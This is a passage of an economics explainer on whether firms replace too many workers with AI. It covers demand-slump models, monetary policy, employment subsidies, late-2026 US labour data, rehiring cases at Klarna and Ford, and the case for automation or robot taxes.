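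Output is inversely proportional to the machines' share, so here it falls to 40/43 of its old level. Workers' income drops by 12%, because they receive a smaller share of a smaller total, while owners' income does not change. Letting firms choose their investment doesn't prevent the slump, because automation makes machines more useful but weak sales make them less profitable, and in the model these effects cancel out.

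As in the industry model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms ignore the sales that other firms lose, but here the economy also produces fewer goods. Even firms that automate can end up selling less than before.

Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump. Their model also leaves out some things that could prevent one: foreign trade, the creation of new tasks for people, and faster scientific discovery through AI, which could raise investment.

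### What a central bank can do

The slump occurs because the central bank does nothing to stop it. If the bank instead adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same advance in AI causes a boom. Firms invest heavily in machines, and output eventually rises by 10%. Workers' consumption falls at first because their share of income drops before much of the productivity gain arrives. Their share falls from 60% to 57%, but total income grows enough to leave them about 4.5% better off in the end. Owners' income rises by about 18%.

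This seriously weakens the demand argument for restraint. A law that kept machines at 40% of tasks would prevent the slump, but it would also give up the extra output and leave workers worse off than in the boom.

However, Fornaro and Wolf chose the 10% gain themselves and call their calibration "highly speculative". They cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by only 1% over a decade. If output rose that little and income shares shifted by the same amount, workers would be about 4% poorer even at full employment. With that shift, workers would gain only if output rose by more than about 5%. Good monetary policy can therefore prevent unemployment without ensuring that workers share in the gains.

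The boom also brings inflation at first. Automation reduces the number of workers firms want at the current wage, so real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so real wages fall through higher prices instead. If real wages have to fall by 2% and wages in money terms stay the same, prices must rise by 2%.

Many people expect AI to hold inflation down. Fornaro and Wolf mention Kevin Warsh, then a possible next chairman of the Federal Reserve, who argued that it would do so by raising productivity. Their model includes this effect, which grows as firms install more machines, alongside one that pushes inflation up. Whether inflation rises depends on which effect is larger. Inflation is most likely when AI replaces many workers but is only slightly better or cheaper than they were. A central bank that refused to accept any inflation would have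 to keep interest rates high early on, and some people would lose their jobs as a result.

### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

A different problem arises when the investment boom ends. While firms are investing heavily, the economy can sustain fairly high interest rates. Afterward, spending depends more on consumption, but more of the income goes to people who save a lot of it, so the central bank has to lower rates to keep everyone employed. If it would need to lower them below zero, it can't lower them far enough, because people can hold cash instead of accepting a negative return. In this situation, called a liquidity trap, output stays below what the economy could produce, and weak sales also discourage investment.

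How likely this is depends on where interest rates start. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the rate that full employment requires ends up only about 0.8 percentage points lower. That is enough to reach the limit because the real interest rate starts at 0.5% and, for simplicity, they do not allow it to fall below zero. But a central bank that keeps inflation at 2% can set its rate at zero and have a real rate of minus 2%. With that much room, their example would avoid the trap. Only a larger shift in income, or another shock at the same time, would produce one.

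The Federal Reserve also has room to cut interest rates, since its benchmark rate was between 3.75% and 4% in late November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). But it is now less free to do so because inflation is above its target.

### Why Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies

An employment subsidy pays part of a firm's wage bill, and a cut in the taxes employers pay on wages works the same way. Fornaro and Wolf favour a subsidy because it helps with both problems. It lowers the cost of labour, so firms can keep people employed with a smaller fall in real wages and a smaller rise in prices. It also moves income to people who spend it. Sending people cash would also support spending, but it would not make workers cheaper to employ.

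In the model, the government pays for the subsidy with a tax on owners. Restoring workers' share of income from 57% to 60% in the example would require a subsidy of 5% of the wage bill, or 3% of total output. In an economy the size of America's, that is more than $900 billion a year.

The subsidy's effect on investment also depends on the state of the economy. At full employment, the subsidy raises workers' consumption, so the central bank has to raise interest rates, and firms invest less. In a slump, the extra spending makes investment more profitable. Fornaro and Wolf therefore advise governments to consider the effects on investment when they set the subsidy.

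The subsidy they model does not restrain automation, because they assume it is small enough that machines remain cheaper for every task machines can do. Firms do hire more people for the remaining tasks. A larger subsidy might lead some firms to keep workers in tasks that AI could do, and would then act partly like an automation tax.

The Economic Policy Institute also recommends the usual policies for raising demand if people do not spend the income gains from AI. In a recession it would increase unemployment benefits, food assistance and the child tax credit, because low- and middle-income families spend most of what they receive. But it points out that America's automatic stabilisers, the programmes that pay out more in a downturn without a new law, are weak. Congress would therefore have to act quickly, which it might not do.

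### The Citrini scenario and Citadel Securities' reply

Early in 2026, two financial firms argued publicly about whether total spending would fall. The argument shows what each side has to assume, but neither firm's text is evidence about what AI is doing to the economy.

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028 and describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and American share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Companies lay off office workers and spend some of the savings on AI, which allows more layoffs. The displaced workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs the same way. The memo calls this a loop with "no natural brake".

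Weak sales would not necessarily force firms to stop buying AI, because a firm can spend more on AI and still reduce its total costs. In the scenario, one invented company quadruples its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million while cutting its staff spending from $100 million to $70 million. But the scenario depends on very large pay losses. Its example is a product manager whose income drops from $180,000 to $45,000 when she becomes an Uber driver, a replacement rate of 25%, compared with about 75% in the Pennsylvania study.

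Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days, objecting to the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Everything a country produces is consumed, invested, bought by the government or exported, so if measured output rises, at least one of these must rise too. Owners also spend or invest some of their profits. If firms tried to replace office workers very quickly, demand for computing power would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

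The accounting point is correct, but it does not rule out a fall in total spending. In the slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe, productivity rises while output and spending fall, and the accounts still balance. Citadel Securities also says a lasting fall in demand would require "near-total labor substitution", but in Fornaro and Wolf's model, replacing labor in 3% of tasks is enough to reduce output by 7% if the central bank does not respond.

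Citadel Securities makes a better argument about policy. It says the slump would require, among other things, that there be no fiscal response, and it expects democratic governments to act before things got that bad. In the CitriniResearch memo, the government is only starting to consider proposals when unemployment has passed 10%. The United States has responded slowly to some downturns, but a two-year delay would be unusual.

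Lichtenberg describes a possibility between the two, which the economic historian Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. Workers can therefore go without gains for decades while total spending keeps rising. That outcome would support the fairness case for restraint, but not the efficiency case.

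### Whether demand is short now

If American firms were short of customers, unemployment would normally rise, inflation would slow and the central bank would cut interest rates. The figures for late 2026 mostly show the opposite. The figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), and Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

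| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% (November 2025) | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.5% (November 2025) | 61.8% (November 2026) |
| GDP growth after inflation, annual rate | 2.2% (second quarter) | 4.3% (third quarter) |
| Consumer price inflation over the year | 3.6% (September) | 3.8% (October) |
| Monthly growth in consumer spending after inflation | 0.1% (September) | 0.0% (October) |
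| Share of disposable income saved | 3.6% (September) | 4.1% (October) |

Consumer spending and private investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8% after inflation in the third quarter. Brown links the upward revision of the growth figures partly to AI infrastructure construction and software investment. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that after a weak November jobs report, economists still expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate at its December meeting.

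Some figures are less reassuring. Consumer spending stalled in October, although one flat month is weak evidence, and incomes that month included one-off Medicare rebates that people may spend later. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports forecasts of 2.9% growth in the fourth quarter, which is slower but still healthy.

Unemployment fell in the year to November 2026, even though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs, because the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about a million. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at 62.5% and employment had been the same, the unemployment rate would be about 5.1%. This is an upper estimate of the weakness missing from the official rate, since many of the people who left the labour force have probably retired or do not want a job. In November the number of people outside the labour force who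 wanted a job fell by 547,000, which is hard to reconcile with a growing number of workers who have given up looking.

Economists disagree about what the jobs report means. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics calls the report "awesomely strong" because employers were running out of people to hire. If he is right, weak job growth reflects a shortage of workers, not of customers. High inflation and fast growth in private spending support this reading for the economy as a whole, though graduates in some fields still struggle to find work.

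Lost sales from AI layoffs also do less harm to the economy as a whole when the Federal Reserve is trying to slow spending. If displaced workers buy less, the Fed does not have to raise interest rates as far, so home builders and other borrowers can spend more. The displaced workers still lose their pay, and the shops near them still lose customers, but at present there is little case for restraining firms to protect total demand.

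This could change. The economy has some features of the early phase in Fornaro and Wolf's model, in which an investment boom pushes up interest rates and prices rise faster than wages. American hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year to November, less than inflation. AI is only one possible cause of this pattern. Xinhua mentions tariffs and supply shocks as explanations for inflation, and there is little sign that AI has reduced demand for labour across the economy. But in the model, demand weakens only after the investment boom ends, so strong demand during the boom would not rule out a shortage later.

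## Other reasons firms may replace too many workers

Even when total spending is strong, a firm that replaces workers can cause losses it has no reason to consider. Taxes and pay rules can make a worker more expensive to the firm than to the economy as a whole. Displaced workers may run out of money or wait a long time for retraining, and firms may stop training beginners. Economists developed most of these arguments with robots and older software in mind, so their estimates may not carry over to AI.

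### Taxes that favour machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, calculated effective American tax rates, which account for deductions as well as official rates. The rate on labour was 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the benefits that people lose by working. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall to 10% came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of machines sooner. The 2017 law allowed full immediate deduction only until 2022, so today's rate may differ.

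Suppose a worker would do a job for $40,000 a year in take-home pay. A machine that can do the same job costs $230,000 and loses 15% of its value each year ($34,500). Its owners want a return of 5% after tax ($11,500), so before any tax is added, the machine costs $46,000 a year. The tax on labour applies to everything the firm pays for the worker, but the tax on the machine applies only to the owners' return.

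| Tax rates | Yearly cost of worker | Yearly cost of machine |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $40,000 | $46,000 |
| 2010s: 25.5% on labour, 10% on machines | $53,700 | $47,300 |
| Best rates in the model: 18.2% on labour, 26.7% on machines | $48,900 | $50,200 |

The firm buys the machine at the tax rates of the 2010s, even though the machine costs $6,000 a year more than the worker before tax. It would keep the worker at the rates that Acemoglu and colleagues consider best. They estimate that moving to those rates would raise American employment by 4% and increase welfare by the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption.

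The $6,000 is a loss to the economy only if the worker ends up without a job. If another employer gets $53,700 worth of work from the same person, the economy is better off with the machine. The tax argument therefore matters most for people who stop working after they lose a job.

The best tax rates also depend on how much investment would shrink if the government taxed it more. In comments published with the paper, two other economists doubted its assumption that capital responds to taxes about as much as labour does. Lawrence Katz pointed out that capital can move abroad, and Eric Zwick cited estimates of capital's responsiveness that were roughly ten to twenty times higher. If they are right, low taxes on machines may be sensible. Zwick also mentioned studies of the faster deductions, which found that employment stayed the same or rose where firms bought more equipment because of them.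 Another study found that such firms employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. So taxes favour machines, but it is unclear whether this eliminates many jobs overall.

### "So-so" automation

Acemoglu and colleagues call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but adds little to output. The worker in the example costs the firm $53,700, of which $13,700 is tax. If AI does the job for $52,700, the firm saves only $1,000. Suppose the worker never finds another job and values the free time as highly as the lost take-home pay. The government still loses $13,700 a year, so the country is $12,700 worse off. If AI does the job for $15,000 instead, the firm saves $38,700, far more than the lost tax.

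So-so automation, which saves a firm little, does harm when a tax or some other distortion makes labour cost the firm more than it costs society. Without such a distortion, a saving of $1,000 would be a small gain. In one model, preventing firms from automating tasks on which they would save less than about 10% raises employment by 1.1% and lowers output by 0.1%, for a net welfare gain of only 0.09%.

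The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that the argument leaves out what workers do next. A supermarket's self-checkout machines may not make cashiers more productive, but they free the cashiers for other work. The argument is also weaker when AI is cheap, because a firm that saves most of a salary has usually produced a real gain. But cheap AI can still be so-so if its work is poor. A chatbot that costs a tenth of an agent's pay saves the company money, but customers may spend twice as long getting an answer.

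### Jobs that pay above the market rate

Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. Economists call this extra pay a rent, and it gives firms a reason to automate these jobs first, even when the machine is a poor use of resources.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $54,000 a year and could earn $40,000 in another job, producing $40,000 worth of work there. A robot can do the warehouse work for $47,000, so the firm saves $7,000 by replacing the worker. The worker moves to the other job and loses $14,000 a year. The firm gains half of that, and the other half is wasted even though the worker found a new job at once, because the robot costs $47,000 and frees up only $40,000 of work.

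In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. Among workers of similar age, education and background, automation reduced wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs with high rents are likely to be. On average, the displaced workers had been earning about 35% more than their time was worth elsewhere. The savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of well-paid jobs offset 60–90% of that gain.

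These estimates depend on wages being rigid. If the warehouse worker could offer to stay for $46,000, the firm would accept and the worker would still earn more than elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the problem disappears when firms and workers bargain over pay and jobs together. Some jobs pay well because they are dangerous or unpleasant, and automating those jobs does some good. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for this, but such adjustments are never perfect. The period they studied ends before generative AI, so the 60–90% figure is not an estimate of AI's effects.

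### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

A displaced worker's income usually falls sharply and then partly recovers. Borrowing against later income would help the worker get through the bad years, but few banks lend to people without a job. An extra dollar in the first year is therefore worth much more to the worker than a dollar ten years later. Firms compare present and future profits using the market interest rate, so they don't take this into account. Automating more slowly would give workers more income in the years when they need it most.

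*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models this process. Workers in automated occupations occasionally get a chance to switch occupations. Those who switch may be unemployed on the way and are permanently less productive in the new occupation. Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to American wages in routine jobs since 1980. Without intervention, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years. The best policy in the model stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to between 6% and 7% over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

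The overall welfare gain is modest, at 0.20%. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) reported an overall gain of 4% in an earlier version. AI could make the gain larger than 0.20% if it lowers wages faster than earlier automation did, because in their experiments the gain grew when the wage gap opened more quickly.

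The government could instead give displaced workers money. Beraja and Zorzi calculated that matching the benefits of the tax would take about $19,000 per displaced worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the long-run value of the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. But most of the $1.1 trillion would move from some people to others, and the economy would lose only from the harm done by the extra taxes.

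### Queues for retraining

Replacing workers quickly can also hurt them by overloading the system that helps them change jobs. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy with a limited number of instructors and training places. When more workers arrive than the system can handle, everyone waits longer, and some give up and leave the labour force. A firm that displaces one more worker ignores the delay this causes for everyone else in the queue.

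Levy Yeyati compared two transitions that eventually automate the same amount of work. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years in the slower transition and 4.4 years in the faster one. Retraining capacity is 2.6% of the workforce a year, which is enough for the slower transition even when displacement peaks. In the faster one, displacement peaks at about 8.7% a year, and 26% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 8% in the slower one. Even in the slower transition, each additional worker displaced at the peak costs others in the queue for retraining the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

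Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. In the model, these benefits outweigh the harm if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by 12.0% if leisure is given no value. Acemoglu forecasts a 1% rise in output over a decade, far below either figure, but others expect much more. The threshold falls to 3.4% with the largest retraining capacity that Levy Yeyati considered, so his results support paying for more training places at least as much as they support slowing AI down.

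### Training the next generation

Beginners often learn by doing simple work next to someone experienced, and the value of that work helps pay for their training. If AI does the simple work more cheaply, training a beginner becomes mostly a cost, which the firm may not recover because the beginner can leave for a competitor.

Suppose a firm loses $100,000 by training a junior, who then produces $150,000 more over the following years because of the training. The economy gains $50,000. But if the firm expects half of the $150,000 to go to the junior or to later employers, it will not hire the junior, because it would get back only $75,000. A firm can still recruit experienced people trained elsewhere, but if all firms rely on this, there will eventually be too few of them.

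Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models practical knowledge that people pick up from colleagues and that is hard to write down or specify in a contract. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output at once but can slow later growth. This can happen even if firms hire as many beginners as before, because fewer of them may work with the best experts. But technology that lets the best experts teach more beginners speeds up growth.

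There is some evidence, beyond the payroll data, that firms are cutting back on juniors. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired fewer technical staff. The drop was mainly among juniors in jobs with a lot of coding, and people did not leave or lose their jobs at a noticeably different rate. The fall in junior hiring is surprising because in experiments beginners tend to gain the most from such tools. In the survey *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 41.9% of firms with persistently falling revenue expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor steadily growing. So firms may also be cutting junior jobs because they are short of money.

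None of this shows that experienced staff are already scarce. If they become scarce, their pay will rise, and more beginners will be willing to accept low wages while they learn, though the need to pay rent limits how low those wages can go. AI may also learn to do the senior work before the shortage arrives, in which case firms that stop training today will have guessed correctly.

### When the firm itself loses

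In the cases so far, the firm profits from replacing workers and has no reason to stop. But if a firm gives work to AI that can't do it, the firm itself loses customers or money. It may then reverse the decision without a law forcing it to, so such mistakes are a weaker argument for restraint.

The best-known reversal is at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. Finextra reports that the company said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Klarna stopped hiring, let its workforce shrink from 5,000 to 3,800 as people left, and hoped to reach 2,000. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the focus on cost had led to "lower quality", and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

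Klarna only partly reversed course, adding human help where quality had suffered while also giving AI more of the work. According to heise online's *After AI offensive*, Klarna already had several thousand human agents at outside contractors, and customers had not always been limited to AI. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the new remote staff would replace those contractors. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left. By early 2026, the company said its AI did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

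Ford is another frequent example. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, reports that the carmaker hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short. The blog SmarterArticles adds that this happened over three years and that many of the engineers were former employees. Some of the 350 were promoted, so not all were dismissed workers who got their jobs back.

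Nobody knows how common such reversals are. The best figure comes from Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs*, which found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer, based on the employment records of 2.4 million people at 142 organisations. Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* gives the period as 2018 to 2024 and counts returns within 15 months. Visier sells workforce software, but records are more reliable than managers' memories. But many of these layoffs came before firms had useful AI, and the figure leaves out jobs that firms refilled with new hires.

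Surveys give much higher numbers. In one by the outplacement firm Careerminds, described by Recruiting News Network, about two-thirds of 600 human resources professionals whose organisations had cut jobs for AI said they had already rehired some of the people. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that 29% of companies had done so in a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half. Such surveys count a company as rehiring even if it dismisses 100 people and takes back three, so they don't measure the share of workers who return.

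One survey's estimate of how many workers were rehired after AI replaced them is hard to believe. SHL, which sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, and SmarterArticles reports that 19.1% of the Americans said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back. That share of all American employees would be about 30 million people, but employers attributed fewer than 200,000 announced job cuts to AI in 2025 and the first eleven months of 2026. Gallup also found that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason for their layoff.

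The consultancy Forrester forecasts that employers will reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, a prediction that has been widely repeated. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester also expects many of the jobs to return abroad or at lower pay. If so, firms could correct their mistakes while the original workers remained worse off.

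### Why firms may adopt AI too slowly

Firms also ignore some of the benefits their use of AI creates for others, which can lead them to replace too few workers. Suppose an insurer could spend $10 million working out how to handle claims with AI. It expects to save only $8 million before competitors copy the method and force prices down, so it doesn't invest. If customers across the industry would have saved $50 million, the investment would have been well worth making for the economy as a whole.

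Katz gives the example of self-driving lorries, which might at first look like so-so automation, displacing many drivers for a small saving. Later they could make long-distance transport so cheap that producers of fresh food or craft goods reach new markets, which would create jobs in warehouses and local delivery. Most of these benefits would go to people other than the first buyers of the lorries. A government that judged the technology by its early results might discourage it.

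Trouble raising money can also keep firms from investing. Beraja and Zorzi note that governments often subsidise investment and research for this reason, or because both benefit others. Their results therefore don't imply that governments should tax automation on balance. A temporary cut in existing subsidies might be enough.

When firms face foreign competition, holding back on automation can hurt workers as well. Katz cites a French study in which automation raised employment in industries that compete internationally, but not in others. A French factory that kept its old methods to protect jobs might have lost its orders to a factory abroad.

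Nobody has measured whether the costs of AI that firms ignore are larger overall than the benefits they ignore, and the answer probably differs from one use to another. When a hospital is the first to find a safe way of using AI for diagnosis, other hospitals learn something valuable. Other companies learn very little from the thousandth installation of the same customer service chatbot, so if the chatbot is barely cheaper than the staff it replaces, there is little benefit to offset the harm to those workers.

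## Taxing or limiting replacement

When a decision imposes costs on other people, the textbook remedy is to charge the decision-maker for them. A factory that has to pay for the extra cleaning its smoke causes will burn less coal, and no official has to decide how much less. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. An automation tax would charge a firm for the sales other firms lose when it replaces workers. Governments and unions can also limit replacement directly, for example by making it harder to dismiss people.

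### The tax that closes the gap

In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task, s, no longer covers the integration cost, kα, and the firm's own share of the lost demand, ℓ/N. Suppose the government charges τ for each automated task. The firm then stops when

s − τ − ℓ/N − kα = 0

so it automates

α = (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k

The rate that is best for the owners of all the firms together is (s − ℓ)/k. The two rates are equal when τ + ℓ/N = ℓ, which gives

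τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

The firm already bears ℓ/N of the demand loss, and the tax charges it for the rest.

In the seven-firm example, w = 1, ℓ = 0.35 and N = 7, so the tax is 0.35 × 6/7, or 0.30 per task. Each firm then automates 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.05, or 35% of its tasks, instead of 65%. For a worker on $50,000 a year, the tax would be $15,000. The AI costs 0.30 per task before tax, so the tax doubles its price.

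Owners gain from the tax only if they get the money back. Every firm pays 0.30 on each of 35 tasks, or 10.5. If the government keeps this, each firm's profit is 88.5, less than with no tax (94.5) or without AI (92.9). If the government returns the revenue to firms in equal amounts, however much each one automates, each firm's profit rises to 99.0, but displaced workers get none of the revenue. Paying them the 10.5 instead would replace about 43% of the income they lose.

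Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest splitting the tax revenue between cash payments and retraining for displaced workers. Cash replaces lost income at once, though it may weaken people's incentive to retrain. Retraining works more slowly, but its gains can last, so the tax could shrink over time. If retraining raised the income replacement rate from 0.3 to 0.6, the right tax would fall from 0.30 to 0.17, and it would reach zero once displaced workers recovered all their pay.

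The two researchers also argue that the government need not get the rate exactly right. A tax of 0.15 would still recover three-quarters of the lost profit. Setting the tax too high is riskier, though. At 0.60, firms would automate only 5% of their tasks, and the loss would be as large as with no tax.

A government could easily set the tax too high, because the right rate depends on facts the basic model leaves out. If AI suppliers and consultants spend a quarter of what they receive on the industry's product, the right tax is only about 0.11. Charging 0.30 in that case would do more harm than having no tax, because it would reduce automation to 37%, when the best level is 57% and firms would choose 69% on their own.

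Other assumptions raise the tax rate. If AI produces 10% more per task than a person, firms also automate to win customers from one another, and holding automation at 35% takes a tax of about 0.45. All these rates are chosen only to maximize total profit. A government that valued a dollar of workers' income at 25 cents of profit would add 0.175 to the basic rate, since each automated task costs workers 0.70.

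### Why other remedies leave a gap

In the model, taxing the profits from AI, which many people prefer to taxing AI itself, does not change how much firms automate. The tax takes the same fraction of every possible profit, so the most profitable choice stays the same. For example, the task that brings a firm to 50% automation adds 0.15 to its profit. With a 25% profits tax, the firm keeps about 0.11 of that, so it still automates the task. Beyond 65%, each further task loses money both before and after tax.

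This result holds only if firms can deduct all their costs at once. If a firm has to spread the deduction for its AI investment over many years, a profits tax discourages the investment and so works partly like an automation tax. A profits tax can also fund help for displaced workers, which narrows the gap by raising their income, but the same money from any other tax would narrow it equally.

Retraining narrows the gap in the same way, but closes it only if displaced workers recover all their pay. The evidence on job loss suggests that a training programme would struggle to achieve this.

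Giving workers shares in their firms does surprisingly little. It has some effect because worker-owners spend part of their profits on the industry's product, so a firm feels slightly more of the demand it destroys. If workers receive a fraction ε of profits, each firm behaves as though the number of firms were

N − λε(N − 1)

where λ is the share of income that workers spend on the product. In the seven-firm example, giving workers half of all profits reduces automation from 65% to 63.6%. Giving them all the profits reduces it to 61.3%, which closes only an eighth of the gap.

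Firms would not voluntarily hand out shares on these terms either. Workers would spend 50 cents of each dollar a firm gave them on the industry's product, and the firm would get back a seventh of that, about 7 cents. But these numbers greatly understate how much share ownership would raise workers' incomes, since workers would receive the profits from automation. Someone whose complaint is about fairness might reasonably prefer share ownership to a tax that keeps people in jobs AI could do.

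### What studies of robot taxes recommend

Most research on taxing machines starts from inequality, not lost sales. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models robots that replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. "Robots" include software or anything else with these two effects. In the model, the government wants to help routine workers but can observe only people's earnings, not their type of work or hours.

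Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers earn $40. A routine worker makes $800 in a 40-hour week. If the government pays a supplement to people who earn $800, a non-routine worker can qualify by cutting their hours to 20. A more generous supplement makes this more tempting, which limits how much the government can pay. A robot tax raises demand for routine workers and lowers it for non-routine workers. If wages moved to $21 and $38, a non-routine worker would have to work about 22 hours to match a routine worker's weekly earnings. Cutting hours would then be less tempting, so the government could pay a slightly larger supplement.

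The drawback of the tax is that firms use productive machines less. A standard result in economics, the production efficiency theorem, holds that governments should not tax the inputs firms use if they can tax each kind of worker separately. Robot taxes make sense here only because the government can't tax workers that way.

Rebelo and colleagues fitted the model to American data. In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. The tax helps people who chose routine work before robots became cheap and can no longer switch. Younger people can still choose, and protecting routine jobs would encourage them to enter occupations that robots are taking over. The tax therefore has no purpose once the older workers have retired. However, a future government would be tempted to extend it,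 and if young people expected that, fewer would learn other skills.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, give the same reason for a tax but make fewer assumptions about how production works. Their formula mainly requires an estimate of how robots change wages at each level of income. In their April 2022 draft, the best tax on robots is between 3.78% and 6.42%. Dizikes's *Should we tax robots?* (2022), an MIT news office article on the journal version, gives a lower range of 1% to 3.7%. The best tax may fall as robots spread, even if inequality is growing, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

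*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) found that the best robot tax is zero in its main case, because the tax discourages investment that makes the economy more productive. Taxing consumption and giving the revenue to unskilled workers did more good. The model compares only the economy's long-run states before and after a change in taxes, so it leaves out the decades of transition, the only period in which Rebelo and colleagues favour a robot tax.

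| Work | Reason for a tax | Best rate | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Other firms lose sales | 100% of the AI's cost in the seven-firm example | Until displaced workers recover their full pay |
| Rebelo and colleagues | A smaller wage gap makes redistribution easier | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% of a robot's price | Three decades |
| Costinot and Werning | A smaller wage gap makes redistribution easier | 3.78–6.42% in the draft, 1–3.7% in MIT's account | May fall as robots spread |
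| *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* | Redistribution to unskilled workers | 0% in the main case | Long run only |

The rates based on inequality are close to the 5% to 7% that Beraja and Zorzi found when displaced workers cannot borrow. The rate in the seven-firm example is so much higher largely because workers there spend half their income on a single industry's product and AI suppliers spend nothing on it. The other rates rest at least partly on data, so they are a better guide to the size of a real tax.

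But those data mostly describe industrial robots and older software, which lowered the pay of people who already earned less than average. AI can also do the work of programmers and financial analysts. If it mainly reduced high salaries, it would narrow the wage gap, and inequality would then be a reason to subsidise AI instead of taxing it.

### Practical objections

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each remedy only by whether it closes the gap, and they acknowledge that a full comparison would include administrative costs and political feasibility. An automation tax could be expensive to administer because tasks have no natural unit. The insurer's claims handlers used to read forms. If customers now type their details into a website that checks them automatically, it is unclear whether the insurer has automated one task or several, or has passed some of the work to its customers.

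Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that buying AI leaves a record, and that a tax authority can demand a firm's purchase and payroll records. These would show what the firm bought and how many people it pays, but not which tasks had moved from people to software.

It is also hard to tell replacement from assistance. Two software companies may buy the same coding tool, one to build more products and the other to employ fewer programmers. A government could instead charge firms that cut jobs while maintaining their output. But this would also catch firms that had hired too many people, as Block did. Firms might also hire fewer people, since they could be charged for cutting those jobs later.

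Taxing all use of AI would avoid these judgements, but it would treat a hospital that used AI to find tumours the same as a call centre that used it to replace staff. Most existing proposals have this weakness. Of the options listed in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), 25 fall on data centres, chips, data, or AI companies and their products. These are easier to measure than automated tasks, but taxing them does not single out firms that replace people. An employment subsidy of the kind Fornaro and Wolf favour avoids the problem by paying firms to employ people, which requires only a count of their employees.

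Foreign competition is a problem for any version of the tax. If one country taxes automation, a firm elsewhere can automate fully and undercut that country's producers, much as Ricardo feared. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or a charge on imports, like those some governments use for carbon emissions. For a carbon charge, inspectors can check how a factory makes steel, but customs officers would find it much harder to discover how much of the work behind an imported accounting service was done by people. The problem is smaller for businesses such as restaurants and hospitals, which have to be near their customers.

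The tax would also raise prices. In the seven-firm example, cutting automation from 65% to 35% raises the product's price by about 6%. Workers can still buy 30% more of it because more of them have jobs, and owners gain if the government returns the revenue. Customers outside the industry can buy 6% less and get nothing in return. A small, temporary tax would raise prices less but also protect fewer jobs.

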